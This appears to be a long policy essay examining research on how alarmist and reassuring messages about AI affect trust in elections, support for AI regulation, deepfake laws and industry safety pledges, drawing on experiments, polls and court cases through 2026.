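The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce trust and satisfaction with democracy. The experiments above are only indirect evidence for this, because they did not mention AI. Alarm about AI might have a larger effect than those experiments found, because AI is newer and can fake a candidate's voice. The effect might instead be smaller if people already assume that much of what they see online is false.

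*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) provides the most direct evidence, from two experiments in June 2024. In one, 1,985 Americans read either a short text or no text. The deception group read that candidates from all parties were using AI to make entirely fictional videos of their opponents, such as videos of them making controversial statements, and that these sometimes spread widely. Other groups read about campaigns using AI to write emails or to tailor messages to voters.

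People who read about deception rated elections 0.10 points less fair on a seven-point scale than people who read nothing. This difference is about 0.07 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 0.28 points to a rise of 0.08, so the experiment does not rule out an effect as large as the alarmist article's effect on satisfaction.

The other experiment recruited about 1,500 each of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some people in each group read that one party's candidates were making such videos. The table shows the change in perceived fairness compared with people who read nothing.

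| Participants | Told that Republicans use AI to deceive | Told that Democrats use AI to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| Independents | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Republicans | +0.03 | +0.09 |

Only the −0.21 and −0.23 estimates were statistically significant, and each was about 0.15 standard deviations. But all four estimates for Democrats and independents were negative and of similar size, so news of AI deception seems to have slightly lowered both groups' belief in fair elections, whichever party was responsible. The results don't establish that Democrats cared only about Republican deception.

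It is harder to explain why Republicans' belief in fair elections did not fall. Their ratings could have dropped, since they averaged 3.4 out of 7, almost the same as for independents, whose ratings did fall. Perhaps many Republicans had made up their minds about American elections after 2020, and reading a paragraph about AI did not change their views.

The questions also limit what these results mean. The fairness score combined three statements, on whether campaigns often break the law to win, whether the country conducts its elections fairly, and whether most campaigns compete fairly. None was about counting votes. Someone who has just read that candidates are faking videos of each other has good reason to think that campaigns compete less fairly, though the text made the practice sound more common than the record of AI misuse in 2024 suggests.

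At least two more experiments should provide better evidence. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, planned one with about 3,500 Australians. Each participant reads about an investigation into an election in an imaginary country. The story varies in three ways:

- who investigated: an electoral commission, independent fact-checkers or a social media platform
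- how much false AI content they found: it dominated online election content, made up a moderate amount or was barely present
- how many voters could recognize AI content: almost none, some or most.

Participants then answer separate questions on trust in the election's outcome, its legitimacy and their satisfaction with democracy. About 1,170 people will read each level of AI content, enough to detect an effect of around 0.12 standard deviations between the most and least alarming levels. Comparisons between two individual versions of the story have much less statistical power, because each version has only about 130 readers.

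The registry entry for *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* lists the experiment as completed on December 19, 2025, but no results seem to be public yet. Because every participant reads something about AI and elections, the experiment can show whether a severe finding damages confidence more than a mild one, but not whether simply raising the subject damages it.

Sanhueza's *AI, Misinformation, and Electoral Integrity* describes a related experiment in Australia and Canada. It varies how different actors acknowledge AI's risks to elections and measures trust in election outcomes and support for democracy. The comparison could be especially useful to electoral commissions, which have to decide whether to warn voters.

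### What surveys add

Surveys show larger differences than experiments do. Before the Australian election, Biddle and colleagues asked people whether generative AI would make elections more or less fair, and afterward they asked many of the same people about democracy and the government.

| After the election | Expected AI to make elections less fair | Did not expect this |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with democracy | 68.4% | 78.1% |
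| Confident in the federal government | 38.6% | 47.1% |

If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the 9.7-point gap equals about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect of the alarmist article in the 2022 experiment.

Much of the gap may have other causes. When the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar differences, and for whether people thought false information had been common in the campaign, the link between worry about AI and satisfaction fell to about 0.11 standard deviations and was only weakly significant. The link with confidence in the government was more robust, at about 0.20. The adjustment could also hide part of a real effect, since worry about AI might make people notice more false information and become dissatisfied as a result.

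Australians who believed that false information was common were much more likely to think that candidates had misused personal data and that foreign groups had influenced the election, but they were no less likely to think that officials had counted votes fairly. This suggests that people can regard a campaign as dishonest and still trust the result.

The same people, however, were somewhat more likely to think that observers had seen irregularities in the count. The format of the questions may explain the contradiction. Participants rated how often each thing had happened, from "never" to "very often", and some people tend to choose "often" whatever the question. These respondents would report both frequent false information and frequent fair counting, which could hide a real link between false information and distrust of the count.

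### Why surveys and experiments give different answers

Distrust can cause worry as well as result from it. Australians who thought government politicians were corrupt were more likely to say that false information had been common, and so were people who had voted for parties other than Labor, which won the election. People who already distrust the government may expect it to misuse or fail to control AI.

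The timing of the Australian survey solves only part of this problem. People gave their views on AI before the election, so disappointment with the result can't have caused those views. But a person who has distrusted politicians for twenty years would probably give gloomy answers in both rounds of the survey. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite an American study by Jones-Jang and colleagues with the same strength and weakness. In a survey conducted twice around the 2018 midterm elections, people who thought they had seen more misinformation were later more cynical about politics.

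Surveys also compare people whose levels of fear may differ greatly, whereas experiments compare people who have and haven't read one more article, which may barely change their fear. In the 2022 experiment, the alarmist text raised perceived threat by only 0.17 points. Based on the correlation between perceived threat and satisfaction in the control group, such a small increase would be expected to lower satisfaction by about 0.04 points, but satisfaction fell by 0.19. Relative to the change in fear, the experimental effect was therefore larger than the correlation implied. This estimate is very rough, and it assumes that the article affected satisfaction only by frightening people, which the result for the balanced article gives good reason to doubt.

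Repeated exposure could also make the long-run effect larger than any single experiment suggests. Suppose each alarming article lowers satisfaction by e, and a share s of the remaining effect survives until the next article. After many articles, the total effect just after reading one approaches

total effect = e / (1 − s).

If e is 0.11 standard deviations, the total would be 0.22 if half the effect lasted and 0.30 if 63% did. A total of 0.30 is as large as the Australian gap, so repeated exposure could in principle produce that gap without any reverse causation. If only a tenth of the effect lasted, the total would be 0.12, and the gap would need another explanation.

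Nobody knows the value of s, because these experiments measured attitudes soon after people had read the messages. The formula is also accurate only if the hundredth article does as much damage as the first, which seems unlikely. People who have read about disinformation for years may hardly react to one more article. The control groups had read plenty of such articles before the experiments began, so comparisons with them can't measure damage that had already happened to everyone.

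A better test would send alarming articles about AI and elections to a random half of a panel every week for two months, and articles on another subject to the rest. Interviews after the first article, after the last and three months later would show whether the effect builds up and how fast it fades. The interviewers should ask about confidence in the vote count separately from satisfaction with democracy, because disbelief in the result is far harder for a country to cope with than dissatisfaction.

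## What alarm does to the governance of AI

Alarm about AI makes people more willing to restrict it. It is much harder to show that politicians act on this, or that the rules they pass are good ones. The claim that alarm improves governance combines four others:

1. Alarm makes people more afraid of AI.
2. Fear makes them support stricter rules.
3. Enough of them care enough to move politicians.
4. The rules that politicians then pass fit the danger.

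Even if each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four are true would be only 24% (0.7⁴). Alarm can also affect governance without involving the public, as when a warning frightens a minister or the head of an AI company.

### From fake videos to a ban on AI

The most direct evidence that alarm raises support for rules comes from the June 2024 experiments on AI in election campaigns. Jungherr and colleagues found that 38% of participants who had read about candidates faking videos of their opponents supported an immediate, temporary ban on building or using powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. Each group had 497 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points.

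People who read the text about fake videos were also more worried about AI in campaigns than people who read nothing. They felt less in control of their own lives, wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections, and were more inclined to put safety ahead of innovation.

Banning all powerful AI is a drastic response to dishonest campaign videos. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people treat a vivid case from politics as an example of what AI does in general. The format may also have raised support for the ban, because participants could agree with both the ban and the milder proposals.

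In the experiment with party supporters and independents, people who read that a party's candidates had used AI to deceive blamed the technology more readily than the candidates, and they did not think less of the party.

Party differences on a ban have since changed. In 2024, among people given nothing to read, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported one. Reading about deception raised support among Democrats, whichever party was responsible for it. By September 2026, 58% of Kamala Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development, according to a Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The two surveys used different questions and samples, but a reversal that large suggests that support for a ban depends on party politics as well as fear.

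### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Even if alarm raises support for rules, it might direct that support at the wrong danger. Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into parts. One part is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may in turn have caused the talk of extinction.

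In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about extinction draws individual people's concern away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines about either extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed in subject but not in tone.

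The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June result was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

One result suggested that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, but it was probably due to chance. In the May experiment, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

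Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that people can worry about both human extinction and present harms such as biased hiring software. A legislature has limited time, though, and a committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend it on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the result, which leaves open how warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A study of hearings and research grants before and after major warnings would test this better than another survey.

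### Why support in a poll is cheap

Many Americans already support restrictions on AI, but how many depends on the proposal. In September 2026, 91% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the country to set guardrails for AI. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% did the reverse. The table compares answers from three polls published between mid-September and early October.

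| Position | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac |
| Pause AI development | 48% | Politico |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | AP-NORC |
| Either slow down or stop | 77% | Quinnipiac |
| Require independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | Quinnipiac |

Quinnipiac offered four answers on the pace of AI development, and 47% chose slowing it down while 30% chose stopping it. The option to slow down probably explains much of the gap between that 30% and the 48% who supported a pause in Politico's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

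People can support safety standards in a poll without paying higher prices, giving up a chatbot or voting against their own party. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but 77% of its respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so for most of them it wasn't a drawback.

People can also support goals that conflict. In a Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, but 79% of all respondents thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted to keep. In January 2024, Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* presented an argument for each side, and 47% of respondents leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up, and 29% towards neither.

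Voters also agree less on who should write the rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, but that voters agreed little on who should regulate AI. In another poll, covered in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician can learn from these polls that voters want something done, but not what they want done or whether they would reward anyone for doing it.

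Pollsters could measure how strongly people support safety standards by asking whether they would still want them if it meant paying $5, $10 or $20 a month for a chatbot they now use free, with the amount assigned at random. If support fell from 86% to 40% at $10 a month, legislators would have good reason to discount the 86%. Pollsters could also ask whether people would vote for the other party's candidate over the issue.

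Opposition to data centers is closer to a real demand because it concerns a particular building and because acting on it may mean giving up local jobs and tax revenue. In a May and June 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 60% of Americans and 52% of Republicans would oppose a data center in their own community, though telling a pollster this takes much less effort than attending a planning meeting.

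### Who moved the politicians in 2026?

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

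The timing is a poor fit for the idea that the companies were giving in to a frightened public. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of Americans held that view in February. AP-NORC's figure in late September, after weeks of warnings, was 64%, though the polls are not quite comparable because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". Public opinion had favored a slower pace for at least seven months before the companies did. The more obvious change in September was that people inside the companies spoke out.

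The companies may have had other motives. A company that fears falling behind has reason to want everyone to slow down together. In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, doubted that the call was a turning point, because other forces were still pushing for faster development.

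President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that he opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Yet on September 29 he and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

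The accord's outside audits resemble the independent standards that 86% of Americans supported, although the commitments are voluntary and the companies hire the auditors. Public fear may have contributed to the accord, with the midterm elections five weeks away, but the companies' own request for a slower pace or a wish to avoid stricter laws may have contributed too. Evidence that fear mattered could include a memo citing the polls, testimony from someone in the negotiations, or a draft that changed after public opinion did. Without such evidence, the accord doesn't show that public alarm changes how AI is governed.

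The midterms are slightly better evidence, since politicians choose campaign themes partly by what they think voters care about. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the publication Transformer, concluded that AI seldom seemed to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favored AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly. But Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a candidate backed by a safety group could have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

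Transformer nevertheless considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though it would need Trump's signature. If such a law passes, fear of AI will be only one possible cause. Voters who were angry about the cost of living may have elected a Congress that happens to favor regulation.

The campaign's themes fit an earlier test by people who want stronger AI rules. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six subjects. Respondents repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

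This method only ranks messages against each other, so extinction could come last and still persuade many people. It also measures what people think would make them act. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought retraining was up to them. The study predates the warnings of September 2026, which reached far more people than earlier ones. Still, the 2026 candidates seem to have reached the same conclusion about which fears win votes.

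### What happened to laws on election deepfakes

The last claim is that the resulting rules fit the danger. State laws on election deepfakes are a good test because there has been time for legislatures to act on the alarm and for the laws to reach the courts. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California passed one the same year. The best-known political deepfakes at that point were demonstrations like Jordan Peele's, so lawmakers were acting on a warning rather than a record of misuse.

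Five states had such laws at the start of 2024. By late 2025, 28 did, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned for them. Alarm contributed to the increase, but so did the fake Biden call in January 2024, which gave legislators a real case to cite. The Texas law would not have covered that call, though, because it applied only to video.

California's newer laws show how alarm can lead to legislation and then to a legal challenge. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice described her as unfit for office. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that such manipulation should be illegal, and in September he signed a law against distributing deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election. Another law required large platforms to remove or label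 such content. Kohls challenged the laws in court.

In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a prominent label, which could have filled the whole screen on a video like Kohls's. Mendez accepted that the state had an interest in protecting elections, but he thought it could do so with less damage to political speech, for example by answering false videos with accurate information. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down the law on platforms, because a federal statute protects them from liability for what users post.

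Kohls and a state legislator also challenged Minnesota's law, but in January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls's labeled parodies were not at risk under the law and that the legislator had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The state had submitted a Stanford expert's statement on the dangers of deepfakes, but the judge excluded it because it cited nonexistent studies that ChatGPT had generated.

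Courts decide whether a law restricts too much lawful speech, not whether the danger is real. But the laws are also poorly matched to the misuse on record. Most fakes in 2024 were cheap fakes, which laws aimed at AI can miss. Anonymous users and foreign governments are hard to prosecute, while the person easiest to reach under California's law was an American who had signed his work and called it a parody.

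Narrower rules are more likely to survive in court. A third California law from the same month requires campaign committees to disclose their own use of AI in advertisements, and Kohls did not challenge it in his case.

### Rules on speech or rules on models

In Jungherr and colleagues' experiment, fear of deception increased support for stricter oversight of AI in elections and for halting AI development. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, an alarmist article about disinformation also made people slightly more willing to restrict speech online. In practice, fear of deception has mostly been followed by rules on speech.

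Newsom's decisions in September 2024 show the difference. Twelve days after signing the deepfake laws, he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He objected that it singled out large models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Supporters of SB 53 mainly cited catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build a weapon, rather than election deepfakes.

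One likely reason is that a deepfake bill protects politicians themselves and costs AI companies little, whereas powerful companies have a reason to fight a bill on advanced models. Fear of deepfakes can raise support for both bills, but legislators can then choose the easier one. People who hope this fear will lead to control of dangerous models may therefore be disappointed.

### The case for alarm

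Supporters of alarm say that a warning has to come before the proof. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that even a small chance of disaster belongs in risk management, and that critics who call extinction warnings "fearmongering" overlook this. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth taking if

reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the precaution.

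Suppose a safety program costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.2 percentage points. It saves $20 billion on average, so it is worth the money even if the loss was already very unlikely.

This is a good argument for precautions, but it doesn't require a one-sided message. Someone can say a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and still ask for the safety program. To justify alarm, its supporters must also argue that calmer messages won't get the program funded.

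Trippenbach and colleagues make part of that claim when they say that elites and institutions decide policy on issues the public doesn't consider important, and that the technology lobby has the advantage there. Public pressure is meant to offset this. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a frightening story that moved the public, but they think it worked because people already had Hiroshima and the Second World War in mind. They therefore want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, which is still an argument for alarm, but about different dangers.

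Supporters also point out that preparation takes time. More than a year passed between SB 1047's introduction and the signing of its milder successor, and AI improved a great deal in the meantime. If lawmakers wait for clear evidence of harm, the rules could arrive too late.

### The case against alarm

Critics of alarm reply that hurried laws can restrict legitimate speech, as California's did. They also worry about fatalism. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press in an interview about the AP-NORC poll that he expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

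General research on fear appeals only partly supports this worry. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 127 articles by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. But many of the messages concerned health risks that a person can reduce alone, by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking, and nobody can reduce the risk from advanced AI that way.

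Climate change is a closer comparison, since addressing it also depends on collective action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information more than any other. No message made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. Alarm about AI may likewise lead many people to post about it and express it in polls, but few to call their legislators.

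Trippenbach and colleagues offer another explanation for why extinction warnings might fail, based on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. The theory is weaker support than they suggest, because 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of its main effects in *Many Labs 4* (2022). People also did not simply reject the warnings of September 2026, since about two-thirds of those in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Because 48% wanted a pause, at least a sixth of Americans saw that much danger and still did not support one.

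Alarm can also cost the people who raise it their credibility if the harm doesn't arrive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a source is reliable. A reliable source's warnings come true 30% of the time, and an unreliable source's 5%. After k warnings that come to nothing, the odds that the source is reliable are

odds = (0.70 / 0.95)ᵏ.

One warning of a disaster that doesn't happen lowers the reader's confidence in the source from 50% to 42%, and five lower it to 18%. A source that is right to warn about unlikely disasters will usually lose credibility this way, because most of those disasters won't happen.

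Loss of trust in warnings can be deadly. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

There is much less evidence that people have tired of AI warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60% through three years of prominent extinction warnings, and that no mass movement formed. People may have tired of the warnings, or may never have found them convincing. The very large audience for Coxon's resignation suggests that any fatigue was not permanent.

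AI warnings also differ from tornado warnings because most have no date, so it is rarely clear when one has failed. Amodei's warning about agent swarms is a partial exception. If nothing of the kind has happened by March 2027, many people may count it as a false alarm, even though he said only that it could happen that soon. They would be less likely to do so if a warning also gave a probability, since someone told that the chance is one in ten should expect nothing to happen nine times out of ten.

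## What reassurance does to the governance of AI

Most Americans don't believe leaders who tell them there is little to fear from AI, but people do respond to facts about how officials protect elections. Almost no research has tested whether either kind of message weakens support for AI rules.

Reassurance can mean three different things:

- a claim that the danger is small, such as "AI will not cause widespread job losses"
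- a claim that someone has the danger under control, such as a company's promise to test its models
- evidence that lets people check, such as a published audit or an explanation of how officials count votes.

The first two rely on people taking someone's word. Evidence may not reassure anyone, because an audit can also find that a model is dangerous.

In the misinformation experiments by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch and by Eberl and colleagues, messages that downplayed the danger reduced fear but did not raise satisfaction with democracy.

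### What works for elections

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of answering false claims of election fraud. Some participants read statements rejecting these claims by people with a political reason to support them, such as Republican judges who had ruled against Donald Trump's lawsuits. Others read how officials protect mail ballots and drop boxes, certify voting machines and maintain voter lists. The second approach is called prebunking because people get the facts before they meet the next false claim. A control group read about subjects such as hiking and sauces.

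The American experiment had 3,772 participants and ran just before the 2022 midterms. The Brazilian one had 2,949 and ran in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. The statements used in the Brazilian experiment came mostly from Bolsonaro's allies.

| Share who agreed | Control group | Statements by allies of the loser | Facts about election security |
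|---|---|---|---|
| Americans: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans only: Biden rightfully won | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazilians: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Brazilians: confident in the 2026 election | 58.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% |

Both messages worked at first. In Brazil, the facts also made people better at telling true statements about elections from false ones. General warnings about deepfakes did not help people tell real videos from fake ones in the same way. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) reviewed nine kinds of intervention and similarly concluded that corrections generally work without making people distrust accurate information.

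In the United States, most of the effects were no longer detectable one to three months later, though a few effects of the security facts could still be detected. Only 54% of participants remained by the last survey, and the later estimates did not differ reliably from the first ones, so the effects may have faded or the sample may have become too small to detect them.

In both experiments, the security facts came with a warning that political groups were trying to mislead voters. Carey and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 2,030 Americans, to test whether the warning helped. The facts significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud when shown without the warning, but none when shown with it. But the two versions differed reliably on only one measure, so the warning looks unnecessary rather than harmful. The clearest sign of harm was among Republicans,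 whose belief in false statements about elections fell from 41.3% to 19.7% without the warning, but only to 24.4% with it.

A longer lesson had larger effects. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026), 871 conservative Republicans took an online course in the last four days before the 2024 election. One group worked through about 24 modules on election security and fraud claims, with an AI tutor to answer questions, while the other studied the branches of government. Both groups were rewarded for learning the material but not for changing their minds.

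The election course raised confidence in American elections by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale (0.64 standard deviations), and by 14.7 points among people who were distrustful at the start. The effects lasted at least two weeks. The course also raised expectations that the 2024 election would be fair, although it never discussed that election. Participants who learned more changed their views more, which suggests that learning the facts caused the change. But few voters would take 24 modules without being paid.

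### Would the same approach work for AI?

Reassurance about elections had strong evidence behind it, because repeated investigations had found no systematic fraud in 2020. Evidence can also support reassurance about political deepfakes, because researchers have counted the known cases from 2024. But no record of past cases could show that advanced AI will stay under control, because much of the feared danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. A company can explain its safeguards, but it would mislead people if it made them confident in safeguards that are unproven.

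It also matters who is speaking. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system is safe. After someone calls it safe, the odds become

odds that it is safe = chance of hearing this if it is safe / chance of hearing this if it is not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system is safe. If the company that made the system would call it safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, the company's statement raises the listener's estimate only to 54%. If a critic of the industry would call it safe 40% of the time when it is and 5% of the time when it isn't, the same statement from the critic raises the estimate to 89%. A known critic of AI companies who vouches for one of their systems is therefore the nearest equivalent of a Republican judge who rejects Trump's fraud claims.

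Neutral institutions could also help if they continue this work. The American security facts came from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Carey and colleagues, the agency no longer helps states respond to election misinformation.

### How people receive reassurance from the industry

On March 10, 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 Americans how much they trusted "leaders in government and the technology industry" who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. The firm's report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), found that 26% trusted the statement and 67% distrusted it, a net rating of −41. A promise that AI would bring economic gains for everyone was distrusted less, with a net rating of −20.

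The technology policy think tank ITIF called the report a Democratic messaging document. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects to questions that made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, and to an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. These criticisms are fair, but the question about trust wasn't slanted in this way. However, it combined government and industry leaders, so nobody can tell which of them people distrusted.

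The −41 may also reflect disagreement with the message more than distrust of the people delivering it. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a May poll, only 11% disagreed that such losses would come within ten years. Someone who expects job losses will distrust a denial from anybody. A pollster could separate the two explanations by randomly attributing the same sentence to an AI executive, a union leader or a university economist.

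Other polls measure trust in the speakers directly. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, not just AI companies such as OpenAI.

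Executives kept trying to calm people about jobs in 2026. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse", Nvidia's Jensen Huang said chief executives were using AI as an excuse for layoffs, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos predicted a labor shortage. Meanwhile, the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71% in Pew's survey. It might have risen further without the reassurance, but we can't tell without a comparison group.

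### Whether pledges and audits weaken support for rules

If people believed that companies had AI under control, they might see less need for laws. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read about AI companies' safety pledges or outside audits and then measured support for regulation.

Two AI experiments come fairly close to testing whether a pledge makes people want less regulation, but neither design shows whether it does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between proposed rules, and randomly varies whether government authorities or technology firms would write each one. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varies what people read about safeguards, then asks whether they support a hypothetical AI project.

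The best evidence comes from environmental policy, and it is mixed. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found almost no evidence that companies' voluntary efforts reduce support for regulation in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste did not significantly change support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants thought that somebody was already fixing the problem,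 a belief associated with less support for regulation, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to fight regulation, which was associated with more support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide program, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop in support of less than two points among people who had taken in the message.

The White House accord of September 2026 resembles an industry-wide program, since most of the leading American AI companies have made commitments under it. Going by these experiments, it probably won't reduce public support for AI laws by much. Kim and colleagues tested only the public, however, so their results don't show how officials would respond. A legislator who wanted to delay a bill could cite the accord as a reason, even if voters had never heard of it.

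How well people think existing rules work may affect their support for AI regulation more than any single pledge does. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that views on whether EU rules were adequate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. But the causation could run the other way, since people who want stricter rules have reason to call the existing ones inadequate.

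Audits may not reassure many people. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews research in which seals of approval increased trust in online shops, but a 2024 study found that AI certification labels had no effect. People who rely on a seal also have to trust the auditor, unless the auditor publishes enough for others to check the audit.

### The British government and mad cow disease

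The British government's reassurance about BSE, or mad cow disease, is an example of reassurance that turned out to be false. Before 1996, officials believed that the risk to people was remote and told the public so. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. By October 2000, more than 80 people had died or were dying of variant CJD, the human form.

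The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied but had been preoccupied with preventing an overreaction to a risk it believed was tiny. "It is now clear that this campaign of reassurance was a mistake," the report concluded. The public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

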